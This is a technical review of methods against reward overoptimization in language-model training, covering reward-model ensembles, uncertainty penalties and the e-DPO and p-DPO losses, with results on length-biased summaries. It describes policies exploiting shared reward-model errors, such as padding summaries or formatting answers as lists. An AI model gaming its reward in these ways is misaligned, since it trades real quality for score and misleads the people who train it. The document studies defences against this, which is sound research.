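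Under reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's scores eventually fell for most single models and many fine-tuning ensembles. With pretraining ensembles, this happened only when the members were the smallest size. Evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more overoptimization than evaluation with the larger reward model, which suggests that a judge trained on the same comparisons shares some of the same errors.

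Eisenstein and colleagues also tried taking the lowest score. This did worse overall than averaging, though cautious rules did slightly better for the smaller models on summaries. The result is weak evidence against worst-case methods, but Eisenstein and colleagues took the minimum separately for each response, while Fisch and colleagues' objective takes it once for the whole policy.

### Splitting the data

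Another option is to train each member on a different subset of the comparisons. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) trained five GPT-2 reward models, each on a shuffled 90% of a dialogue dataset of about 160,000 comparisons. The models averaged 67% accuracy on test data, and their disagreement supplied the uncertainty estimates for a modified DPO loss.

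The training sets overlap so much that a wrong label will often appear in all of them. If the five draws are independent and each contains 90% of the comparisons, a given comparison appears in all five 59% of the time ($0.9^5$). Some developers instead use bootstrapping, which draws a dataset of the original size with replacement. Each member then trains on only about 63% of the distinct comparisons, and the chance that a given one appears in all five datasets falls to 10%.

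Disjoint splits make the members' training data differ most, because each label is used to train only one member. But with five members, each gets only a fifth of the data. Coste and colleagues gave every member the full dataset because training on less data raises the validation loss and hurts performance. Barla and colleagues use disjoint splits, but to train policies instead of reward models.

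Splitting the data at random does not expose a bias that runs through the whole dataset. If raters favour long responses, that preference appears in every fifth of the data. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on disjoint splits, optimized a policy against one and measured it with the other. The second model's scores also rose, but the two models' scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. Because both reward models were built on base models with the same pretraining data, Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that this gap understates the problem.

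### Adapters, shared layers and checkpoints

Five full reward models take a lot of compute to train and a lot of space to store, so several groups have tried sharing most of the network across models. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each pretrained weight matrix, adds to it a product of two thin matrices, $BA$, and trains only $A$ and $B$. In an adapter ensemble, every member has its own $A$ and $B$ on top of the same frozen weights.

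Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that members built this way were too alike for their disagreement to measure uncertainty well, so they add a term to the training loss. They stack the $A$ matrices of all the members into one tall matrix. Its rank is the same as a single member's if the members are copies of each other, and grows with every member if they point in independent directions. Rank is hard to optimize directly, so they increase the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. They divide it by the overall size of the matrix so that larger weights alone cannot raise it.

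With five adapters on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the diversity term raised accuracy on a dialogue dataset from 71.0% to 72.0%. A single fully fine-tuned model reached 68.5%. On a smaller model trained for summaries, the term did not change accuracy. Zhai and colleagues also report better calibration on the larger model, but the numbers are hard to interpret. The reported calibration error is close to 0.5 for every method, whereas a model that picked the right response 70% of the time and assigned 50% confidence to every pair would have an error of 0.2.

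The ensembles' behavior during policy training gives better evidence for the diversity term. The plain ensemble's disagreement rose sharply early on, so it could not distinguish good responses from those of a heavily over-optimized policy. The diverse ensemble's disagreement rose gradually. A policy trained on the diverse ensemble's average reward still over-optimized badly, until Zhai and colleagues subtracted a penalty for disagreement. They warn that the penalty can also discourage good responses, and that computing the nuclear norm takes extra time.

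*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) shares even more of the network, with three linear scoring layers on top of one reward model. In a PPO test with 1.3-billion-parameter models, this performed about as well as three separate reward models. However, *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) summarizes a study of best-of-n sampling in which adapter ensembles were comparable to full ensembles, but ensembles that varied only the last layer brought limited improvement.

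Another way to save computation is to average the weights of several reward models into one, as *UMM-RM* (2025) describes. The merged model may be more reliable than the models it combines, but it gives only one score, so a worst-case method has no disagreement between models to use.

The ensemble that takes the least compute to build consists of checkpoints saved during a single training run. Fisch and colleagues tried this and saw no gain. They don't explain why, but the likely reason is that the checkpoints share their data, base model and seed, and differ mainly in how long they were trained. An early checkpoint could also make the policy too cautious, as could any barely trained reward model in the set.

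### Why agreement is weak evidence

Even reward models with separate pretraining can all make the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found five patterns in the policy's outputs that every member of their pretraining ensembles rewarded. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected responses were formatted as lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the post. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

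Eisenstein and colleagues explain this with an earlier finding about ensembles. Disagreement among an ensemble's members is a good measure of uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad examples, but it underestimates uncertainty far from the training data. Optimization can push a policy into regions where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

A formula in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) shows how much correlated errors limit an ensemble. Suppose the true reward gap between two responses is 1, each of $m$ members estimates it with an error of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the errors of any two members have correlation $\eta$. The average of their estimates ranks the pair correctly with probability

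$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sigma^2\,(1+\eta(m-1))}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=1$, one member is right 84% of the time and five members with independent errors 99% of the time. If the correlation is 0.5, five members are right only 90% of the time, and no number of members gets past 92%.

This calculation is still optimistic, because it assumes that each member's errors average out to zero. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) treats reward models as independent draws from one training procedure and optimizes a policy for the average of $n$ of them. Its Theorem 3 shows that as $n$ grows, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy optimized for the procedure's mean reward, with a difference that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. That second policy is the best possible if the mean reward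 is correct, but if every training run inherits the same bias, a larger ensemble removes only the noise around that bias.

Taking the minimum across reward models does little better than averaging them when they share the same error. Suppose five models score a padded summary between 0.48 and 0.52 above a concise one, when the two are equally good. Taking the minimum lowers the estimated gap from about 0.50 to 0.48, but the true gap is zero. The spread only measures how much the models disagree, so it can be small even when they are all far from the truth.

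A policy trained against an ensemble moves towards responses that all the members score highly, including those they all overrate. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point about judges trained on related data, architectures and preference signals. It also cites a result by Chen (2026) that correlations between pairs of models cannot show how often all the models fail together, so weak correlations between the members' errors don't rule out joint failures.

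Distillation on a fixed dataset avoids part of this problem, because the policy isn't generating new responses to get a high score. But in the simplest method, the reward models score the same pairs they trained on. Models that fit the same label tend to agree on that pair even if the label is wrong. Developers would estimate the uncertainty better by scoring new responses, or by leaving each pair out of some models' training data.

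### Subsets with different length biases

When developers know which mistake the reward models in an ensemble are likely to share, they can deliberately make the models differ on it. Fisch and colleagues did this for length, using Reddit summaries.

They first trained an "oracle" reward model on the human comparisons and relabelled every pair with it, so that they could later use the oracle as the true reward. After relabelling, the longer summary won in 61% of the pairs where one was at least 10% longer. To control the length bias, they then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won a chosen fraction of the time, from 20% to 80%.

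The ensemble for each training set has five reward models, each trained on a different subset of that set. In the five subsets, the longer summary was preferred 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time. All five models started from the same language model, PaLM 2 XS, so none of their disagreement comes from differences in pretraining.

The effect is easiest to see for reward models that look only at length. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each would learn the following advantage for a longer summary:

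| How often the longer summary wins | Reward advantage of the longer summary |
|---|---|
| 20% | −1.39 |
| 40% | −0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 80% | 1.39 |

The first model scores a policy below the reference policy if its summaries get longer, and the last model does so if they get shorter, so changing length alone cannot improve the policy's worst-case score. Real reward models also respond to other qualities, and a policy can still gain from improvements that raise its score under all five. Fisch and colleagues found the ensemble most useful when the training data favoured short summaries, contrary to the oracle's preference.

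Rebalancing discards data. If the longer summary wins in 20% of 30,000 pairs, it wins in only 6,000. A subset where it wins 80% of the time can then have at most 7,500 pairs, a quarter of the original dataset.

The bigger limitation is that developers must already know about the bias and be able to measure it. Length is an ideal case, since a computer can count words and researchers have long known that reward models favour longer text. The preference for lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found would have been harder to anticipate, because lists were equally common among chosen and rejected responses. A bias unrelated to length would remain about equally strong in all five subsets. The experiment also favoured the method, because Fisch and colleagues created the bias by choosing which pairs to include, and built the ensemble by varying that same choice.

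### Uncertainty from a single reward model

Some methods estimate uncertainty without training several models. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues take a Bayesian approach. They train one reward model with adapters, then measure how sharply the training loss curves around the final adapter weights. The lower the curvature, the more the weights can change without fitting the data much worse. They use the Laplace approximation, which treats the plausible weights as a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. Its covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is the inverse of the curvature.

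The variance of a response's score is then

$$\Lambda(x,y) = \nabla_\theta r(x,y)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,\nabla_\theta r(x,y),$$

where $\theta$ here stands for the adapter weights. It is large when the score depends on weights that the data leave uncertain. Yang and colleagues subtract a multiple of either the variance or the standard deviation from the reward.

They tested this with a 70-million-parameter reward model and up to 12,500 responses per prompt, again treating a large reward model's scores as the true scores. Without the penalty, the true score eventually fell as the number of responses grew. The penalty made this decline much smaller. A developer can also apply the method to each member of an ensemble. The method's main weakness is that it considers only weights close to one trained solution, so it is unlikely to reveal errors caused by the base model or biased labels.

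Other reward models output both a mean and a variance for each response, as *RewardUQ* describes. That variance captures noise in the preferences. If raters split evenly over a pair, more labels would only confirm the split. Pessimism mainly addresses a different uncertainty, which comes from too little relevant data.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, look for unfamiliar responses instead. They train a smaller network on ordinary samples from the policy to predict the internal features that a frozen reward model computes for each response. The network's error is small on responses similar to those samples and large on unusual ones. Their method, called caution, subtracts a multiple of the squared error from the reward. The name refers to curiosity methods in reinforcement learning, which use the same kind of error as a bonus for exploring.

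They trained the predictor on responses to GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and also tested it on the harder MATH-500 and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the method chose among 512 responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
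| Reward minus prediction error | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Lowest prediction error alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

Caution clearly helped, but on the two unfamiliar benchmarks the best choice was to ignore the reward model. Much of the gain there seems to come from choosing typical responses instead of relying on a poor reward model. The features also mattered. Yu and colleagues' best accuracy on GSM8K with 512 responses was 81.0% when they trained the predictor on the reward model's features and 74.9% when they trained it on the outputs of a random network.

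They also prove, in a simplified linear setting and under strong assumptions, that the advantage over ordinary best-of-n sampling grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n}$. However, caution penalizes unfamiliar responses even when they are excellent, and it does not correct any wrong rewards given to familiar ones.

### Costs

Using several reward models adds little overhead to training the policy by distillation, because each model scores the dataset only once. Fisch and colleagues point out that this scoring can run in parallel and that scoring a response is much faster than generating one. With five reward models and 30,000 pairs of responses, 300,000 scores are computed and stored before policy training begins. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, every reward model has to score new responses throughout training.

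The ensemble members never need to be in memory at the same time, so for distillation the main benefit of adapters is that they take less compute to train and less space to store. Zhai and colleagues' adapters had 1.25% as many parameters as the Llama 2 model they modified. Caution needs two forward passes per response beyond the reward model's own, and these can run in parallel.

Training the reward models takes most of the compute. According to Coste and colleagues, fine-tuning several copies of an existing model takes little compute compared with pretraining a larger one. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds lose that advantage because they repeat pretraining, the most compute-intensive stage, for every member. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained T5 models for others to reuse, but a developer who wants the same diversity with a newer base model would have to pretrain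 it several times.

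## Distilling an ensemble into the policy: the e-DPO algorithm and its results

Once developers have a set of reward models, they still need a loss that gradient descent can minimize. Each reward in the set has its own optimal policy, and Fisch and colleagues prove that the solution is whichever of these policies is closest to the reference policy in forward KL. Restricting a neural network to a handful of exact policies is awkward, so Fisch and colleagues replace the restriction with a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from all of the reward models.

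### The loss and the training loop

The ensemble version, e-DPO, minimizes

$$\min_{i}\,\mathcal{L}_{\rm distill}(r_i,\pi_\theta)\;+\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm ref}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big].$$

The first term is the distillation loss for the reward model that the policy matches best. The second is the forward KL penalty, and a larger $\gamma$ keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. The other variants change or drop parts of this loss:

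| Variant | What the policy is fitted to | Reward models | Forward KL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| d-DPO | Reward gaps | One | No |
| dp-DPO | Reward gaps | One | Yes |
| e-DPO | Reward gaps of the closest model | Several | Yes |
| p-DPO | Human labels, through the DPO loss | None | Yes |

Training with e-DPO goes as follows:

1. Train each reward model on its own subset of the comparisons.
2. Score both responses in every pair with every reward model, and store the gaps.
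3. Draw a mini-batch of pairs and compute the policy's implicit reward gap on each.
4. For each reward model, average the squared difference between its gaps and the policy's.
5. Keep the smallest average and discard the others.
6. Add $\gamma$ times an estimate of the forward KL, update the policy, and return to step 3.

In their main experiment, Fisch and colleagues trained five reward models, each for 3,000 steps on batches of 64 pairs. They trained the policy for 10,000 steps on batches of 16, or about five passes over 30,000 pairs. They raised $\gamma$ steadily from 0.0001 to 0.01, but later found that a constant value worked about as well.

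Each policy trained on 32 TPU v3 chips and each reward model on 16, both at roughly 0.1 steps per second. That comes to about 890 chip-hours for a policy and 130 for a reward model, so five reward models add about 75% to the compute for one policy. The added compute per policy falls if developers reuse the stored scores for several policies, as they would when tuning $\beta$.

### Estimating the forward KL

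The forward KL for one prompt is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm ref}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}[\log\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)].$$

Training cannot change the first average, so lowering the KL means raising the log-probability of responses sampled from the reference policy. In effect, the penalty is supervised fine-tuning on the reference policy's own output. The reference policy never changes, so developers can generate these samples before training starts.

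An estimate based on the responses already in the preference pairs would take less computation, but it is only correct if those responses came from the reference policy. Fisch and colleagues got slightly better results in early experiments with fresh samples. The penalty slowed the fall in probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses, even though neither appeared in the penalty.

A value of $\gamma$ as low as 0.01 can matter a lot, because very different policies can minimize the distillation loss. Suppose the reference policy gives three responses equal probability, and the only training pair contains the first two. The reward model's target makes the first response four times as likely as the second. The distillation loss is then zero for a policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.53, 0.13 and 0.33, and also for one that gives them 0.0008, 0.0002 and 0.999.

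The forward KL distinguishes the two policies because it splits into one part that depends on the ratio within the pair and another that depends on the pair's total probability. The second part is zero only when the pair's total is the same as under the reference policy, here two thirds. The first policy is therefore better for any positive $\gamma$. This addresses the main weakness of plain distillation, which does not control how much probability goes to text outside the data. It may also explain why the value of $\gamma$ made little difference, although a real training run with a tiny $\gamma$ may stop well short of the exact minimum.

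### What the inner minimum selects

The e-DPO loss and the worst-case objective both contain a minimum over reward models. The minimum in the objective selects the reward model that scores the policy lowest, while the minimum in the loss selects the one closest to the current policy, which can be the one that scores the policy highest.

Suppose a mini-batch has two pairs and $\beta=0.1$. If the policy's log-ratio differences are 10 and 4, its implicit reward gaps are 1.0 and 0.4.

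| | Gap on pair 1 | Gap on pair 2 | Mean squared difference from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 1.0 | 0.4 | |
| Reward model A | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.205 |
| Reward model B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.325 |

The loss uses model A's value of 0.205. If the estimated forward KL is 3 and $\gamma=0.01$, the total is 0.235. The distillation part of the update pushes the policy's gaps up towards 1.4 and 0.9. Model B has a smaller reward gap for both pairs, so the policy's improvement is smaller under B's rewards. B would therefore be the worst case in the original objective, but it has no influence on this update.

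The result would be different at the start of training. The policy is then identical to the reference policy, so its gaps are all zero, and the loss is 1.385 for A and 0.065 for B. The algorithm uses the smaller loss, which is B's, and moves the policy towards B's smaller gaps. Starting from the reference policy therefore makes training somewhat cautious in itself. Like the theorem, it also favours reward models with compressed scores.

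The rest of the caution has to come from the KL term, which barely changes the gaps. Suppose a prompt has only two responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and the reward model's gap is 2. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.01$, the loss is lowest at an implicit gap of 1.975. At these settings, the penalty mainly preserves the probability of responses outside the pairs.

The KL term can also determine which reward model the policy fits. With full coverage and no penalty, each reward model's optimal policy has zero loss, so they tie. A small penalty breaks the tie in favour of the optimal policy nearest to the reference policy, consistent with the theorem. But gradient descent may not find that policy. Once training brings the policy close to the optimal policy for reward model A, the loss is computed against A and keeps moving the policy towards A's optimum, even if the optimal policy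 for another reward model, B, would have a lower total loss.

Fisch and colleagues also depart from the theory by taking the minimum separately for each mini-batch, rather than once over the whole dataset as in the formula. A policy can then match one reward model on some batches and another on the rest. This in effect enlarges the set to include rewards that agree with different reward models on different prompts. A larger set can allow a policy closer to the reference, so this shortcut could make e-DPO more cautious than the formula suggests.

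### The enlarged reward set

Because the loss penalizes mismatches instead of forbidding them, the trained policy doesn't match any reward model exactly. Proposition 4 of Fisch and colleagues describes the set of rewards that the loss covers in effect. For any positive, finite $\gamma$, there is a number $\lambda$ such that the best policy under the loss is also the closest to the reference policy among all policies that are optimal for some reward in

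$$\mathcal{S}_\gamma=\bigcup_i\Big\{\tilde r:\ \mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta r_i-\Delta\tilde r)^2\big]\le\lambda\Big\},$$

where $\Delta r$ is the gap that a reward gives to a pair. If $\lambda=0.04$, for example, the set contains every reward whose gaps differ from those of at least one reward model by a root mean square of 0.2 or less.

The proof sets $\lambda$ to the distillation loss of the optimal policy. If another policy had a distillation loss no higher than $\lambda$ and was closer to the reference policy, its total loss would be lower than the optimal policy's, which is a contradiction. Developers therefore choose $\gamma$, and $\lambda$ follows from it. They could estimate $\lambda$ from the distillation loss at the end of training, but the result assumes an exact minimum over all policies and data that cover every pair of responses.

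With one reward model, $\mathcal{S}_\gamma$ is convex, so the proof of the theorem can validly swap the maximum and minimum. dp-DPO therefore optimizes the worst case over rewards near that model. The proof does not establish that e-DPO solves its worst-case problem, because $\mathcal{S}_\gamma$ is generally not convex when there are several models.

The consequences are worst when reward models contradict each other, as in the earlier example with rewards (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and $\beta=1$. The policy with the best worst case in that example is the reference policy. But with $\gamma=0.01$, the e-DPO loss is lowest at an implicit gap of 1.998 or −1.998, so the trained policy gives one of the responses 88% of the time, even though the reward models are evenly split.

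The algorithm could be repaired in the same way as the theorem, by comparing the policy with the closest weighted average of all the reward models instead of the single closest model. Fisch and colleagues did not try this, so their results are for the version that keeps one reward model per batch.

### Results on biased summaries

The main test was the length-bias experiment on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, evaluated with the oracle reward model. It used seven training sets, in which the longer summary was preferred 20%, 30% and so on up to 80% of the time. For d-DPO and dp-DPO, the single reward model was trained on the biased set without modification.

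Like the reward models, the policies started from PaLM 2 XS, a small Google language model, and were first fine-tuned on human-written summaries. Fisch and colleagues compared their variants with DPO and IPO. They tried seven values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100 for each DPO variant and seven values of IPO's corresponding parameter, and used a validation set to choose among them. They then measured how much higher each policy's summaries scored with the oracle, on average, than those of the fine-tuned starting model.

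Every method improved on the starting model at every level of bias. The ranking depended on the direction of the bias:

| Longer summary wins | Result |
|---|---|
| 20% to 50% | d-DPO, dp-DPO and e-DPO all beat DPO and IPO (p < 0.01), and e-DPO was generally best |
| 70% and 80% | d-DPO was best and beat DPO and IPO (p < 0.01) |

The e-DPO paper claims no significant difference at the 60% level, which is the closest to the 61% in the relabelled data before the researchers added any bias. The clear gains are all on training sets that they deliberately skewed.

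The oracle tends to prefer longer summaries, so a training set that favours short ones introduces the wrong length bias. An ensemble that includes reward models with the opposite bias can correct it. When the training set favours long summaries, its bias mostly matches the oracle's preference, so hedging against that bias reduces reward. This is consistent with d-DPO's lead at 70% and 80%.

Fisch and colleagues found that p-DPO, which adds the forward KL to plain DPO, had no benefit relative to the distilled methods, and they conclude that the distillation loss itself is important. Plain d-DPO, which does not use pessimism, already beat DPO at 50% and below, so much of the improvement comes from having a separate reward model.

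The evaluation may favour distillation somewhat, because the oracle is a reward model built on the same language model as the reward models being distilled and may extrapolate in similar ways. The error bars reflect only the uncertainty from the finite sample of test summaries. Pilot runs suggested that the results were fairly stable across random seeds, but Fisch and colleagues did not study this for all methods because of the cost. The best $\beta$ also fell as the share of wins for longer summaries rose, so a developer who doesn't know how biased the data are would find it harder to choose $\beta$.

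### Which reward model the policy matched

To find out why the ensemble helped, Fisch and colleagues recorded which of the five reward models was closest to the policy on each training example. The closest model varied between examples, but when the training set favoured short summaries, it was mostly one trained to favour long summaries, and vice versa. Fisch and colleagues suggest that e-DPO works because the policy can learn from reward models that do not share the bias of its training data.

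The inner minimum probably explains this pattern. Suppose quality alone puts every chosen summary 2 points ahead, and each reward model adds or subtracts the length effect it would learn from its own subset. If the shorter summary is chosen in 80% of pairs, the reward model that favours short summaries adds its length effect to the quality gap on most pairs, and its mean squared gap is 9.2. The model that favours long summaries subtracts its length effect on most pairs, so its mean squared gap is 2.6. A policy that starts with gaps of zero is therefore closer to the second model.

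If this is right, the correction is a useful coincidence, because the reward model with the opposite bias has the smallest gaps on the biased data and e-DPO starts by moving towards small gaps. The algorithm does not need to find the worst case. The analysis also lacks an important control, a single reward model trained on a balanced subset. If the policy mostly learns from one or two of the five reward models, rebalancing the data for length might give the same gain with less compute.

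Building this ensemble requires developers to know about the length bias, just as rebalancing would. The experiment is good evidence that e-DPO can exploit reward models that differ on a known bias, but it provides none about biases nobody has identified.

### Results without an added bias

Fisch and colleagues also tested the methods on Anthropic's Helpfulness dataset of dialogue comparisons, without adding any bias. They used Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge.

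| Comparison | Wins (%) | Ties (%) | Losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-DPO against the starting model | 65.8 | 1.3 | 32.9 |
| d-DPO against the starting model | 65.6 | 1.0 | 33.3 |
| DPO against the starting model | 64.2 | 1.0 | 34.8 |
| e-DPO against DPO | 49.7 | 3.4 | 46.9 |
| d-DPO against DPO | 48.2 | 3.6 | 48.2 |

The gains are tiny. In direct comparisons with DPO, d-DPO tied exactly, and e-DPO won 2.8 percentage points more often than it lost. A difference of that size would need about 4,700 comparisons to be statistically significant at the 5% level, but Fisch and colleagues give neither the number of comparisons nor a confidence interval. They also did not report dp-DPO or p-DPO results on this dataset, so it is unclear whether e-DPO's lead came from the ensemble or the KL term.

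### Later comparisons

Other groups have since used these methods as baselines for their own. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) ran e-DPO with three reward models. They trained policies based on Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini on the Reddit comparisons, then had GPT-4o compare the policies' summaries of news articles with human-written ones. The human-written summaries beat those from DPO 58.5% of the time and those from e-DPO 54.4% of the time. (The paper's text describes these results the other way round, but only this reading fits its ranking of the methods.) With about 990 comparisons for each method, the difference suggests e-DPO did better, but it falls just short of statistical significance if the two samples are treated as independent.

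On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions, e-DPO showed no sign of a gain over DPO. Nath and colleagues' own method beat e-DPO 62.0% of the time and DPO 61.6% of the time. However, their three reward models differed only in the random starting weights of the scoring layer, so the ensemble was weak, and the test included nothing like the length-biased subsets.

Nath and colleagues object that e-DPO needs a carefully built ensemble and a lot of compute, which is fair. They also present a lemma that the distillation loss, like DPO's, sends the probability ratio to infinity on pairs where raters are evenly split. This contradicts their assumptions. They assume finite rewards and show that an evenly split pair has a reward gap of zero, and the distillation loss on such a pair is lowest when the policy leaves the ratio unchanged. They derive the infinite ratio by applying a result about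 DPO to the distillation loss. The lemma would hold only if the reward model's gaps grew without bound.

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) replaced the labels in a dialogue dataset with random ones, then trained a reward model and a DPO policy on it for three passes, both starting from the same 1.4-billion-parameter model. The DPO policy memorized the random labels almost perfectly. The reward model's loss stayed near the level of guessing, which means it learned no large reward gaps from the noise. A longer run or a higher learning rate might change this, but the result supports the assumption behind distillation that a separate reward model gives more moderate targets than DPO's implicit reward model.

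They also ran d-DPO, which uses a single reward model and no KL term. In a controlled test with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, a larger reward model supplied the labels and evaluated the results. They repeated the test after flipping some of the labels at random. They also trained larger models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses with AI-generated ratings, and tested them on public benchmarks.

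| Test | DPO | d-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: wins over the starting model, no added noise (%) | 78.6 | 79.5 |
| Pythia: same, 30% of labels flipped (%) | 66.0 | 68.4 |
| Pythia: same, 45% of labels flipped (%) | 52.1 | 52.4 |
| Pythia: wins over the dataset's chosen responses, no added noise (%) | 47.9 | 49.7 |
| Pythia: same, 30% of labels flipped (%) | 32.3 | 42.1 |
| Pythia: same, 45% of labels flipped (%) | 23.1 | 23.3 |
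| Mistral 7B: AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length (%) | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3 8B: AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length (%) | 18.2 | 17.3 |
| Mistral 7B: average of six knowledge and reasoning tests | 59.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3 8B: average of six knowledge and reasoning tests | 63.5 | 64.2 |

Distillation helped most with 30% of the labels flipped, where d-DPO's win rate over the chosen responses was almost 10 points higher. With no added noise the gain was small, and at 45% the labels were so close to random that neither method could learn much. This matches Fisch and colleagues' results, where distillation mattered most when something was wrong with the data. The benchmark results on the larger models are mixed. Zhang and colleagues took the baseline scores from earlier work, so differences in training may account for some of the gaps.

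Their own method did better than d-DPO in the controlled test, with an 82.7% win rate over the starting model. It trains the policy to match the reward model's predicted preference probability instead of its reward gap, and gives some weight to the original label. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes a similar method by Yun and colleagues (2025), a soft version of DPO with labels computed from rewards. If the original label gets no weight, their loss and d-DPO's have the same optimum on a pair but penalize errors differently. If the target gap is 8 and the policy's gap is 5, the squared error is 9, but the predicted probability is 99.3% instead of 99.97%. Matching probabilities therefore puts less emphasis on pairs where the better response is already obvious.

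Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, used the distillation loss with UltraFeedback's ratings as the target, so they needed no reward model. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the models' answers against GPT-4's on two benchmarks. On average, distillation did worse than two of their own methods that combine ratings with preference labels. It gave good results only when they cut the learning rate to a tenth of the value they used for most methods.

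One of those two methods adds the DPO loss to the distillation loss. With the chosen weight of 50 on the distillation loss, the DPO loss moves the best implicit gap on a pair by at most 0.01, so the two methods have almost the same target. Their results probably differ more because of the learning rate and other training details than because of the missing preference labels.

Viano and colleagues also state an error bound for distillation that grows roughly in proportion to the largest possible reward, while known bounds for DPO grow exponentially with it. The bound assumes that the ratings are correct on average, with normally distributed noise. A reward model that has learned to favour long summaries doesn't give ratings that are correct on average, because it consistently scores those summaries too high.

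## Worst case over every reward that fits the data: DPO with an added likelihood term

An ensemble protects only against mistakes on which its members differ, and developers have to train every member. The alternative is to consider every reward function that explains the preference data almost as well as the best one. The worst case over this set reduces to the DPO loss plus a term that raises the likelihood of certain responses, so developers don't have to list the reward functions or train a reward model.

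### Rewards that fit nearly as well as the best

Fisch and colleagues call their version p-DPO. It adds the forward KL penalty from e-DPO to the ordinary DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm p\text{-}DPO}=\mathcal{L}_{\rm DPO}(\pi_\theta)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm ref}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big].$$

The argument that gave e-DPO its enlarged reward set works here too. Let $\lambda$ be the amount by which the trained policy's DPO loss exceeds the lowest possible DPO loss. The trained policy is then the closest to the reference among all policies that are optimal for some reward in

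$$\mathcal{S}_\gamma=\Big\{r:\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal D}(r)\le\min_{r'}\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal D}(r')+\lambda\Big\},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal D}(r)$ is the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset. By the nearest-policy rule, this policy also has the best worst case over $\mathcal{S}_\gamma$, as long as the maximum and minimum can be swapped.

The swap is valid here because the set of rewards is convex. The function $-\log\sigma$ is convex and its argument is a difference of rewards, so if two rewards both fit the data to within $\lambda$, any weighted average of them does too. If the data are too sparse to rule out either of the contradictory rewards (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the set also contains their average, (0, 0), which the two-model ensemble lacked. Rewards in the set can be arbitrarily large, but Sion's minimax theorem requires only one side of the problem to be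 compact, and the set of policies over finitely many responses is compact.

For example, take two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, one label in favour of the first, and $\beta=1$. Plain DPO widens the gap forever. p-DPO stops:

| γ | λ | Smallest reward gap in the set | Probability of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 3.04 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
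| 10 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.55 |

In each row the set contains every gap from the smallest value upwards, and the policy settles on the smallest.

This set is much richer than an ensemble, but its breadth is a drawback for responses that appear in no comparison. The set includes rewards that score such a response extremely high and others that score it extremely low, so the data provide no basis for changing its probability. A trained reward model would have estimated its reward from similar responses. A neural policy also generalizes from similar responses, but the rewards that a given network can represent do not usually form a convex set, so the worst-case interpretation is an approximation for real models. If most of the labels share a bias, the rewards that fit them best will share it too.

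### An adversary that has to fit the data

Liu and colleagues reach almost the same loss by another route. Earlier theoretical work had taken the worst reward inside a confidence region, which is hard to compute for a language model. They let an adversary choose any reward and charge it for fitting the data badly:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r}\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref})\big]+\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal D}(r)\Big\}.$$

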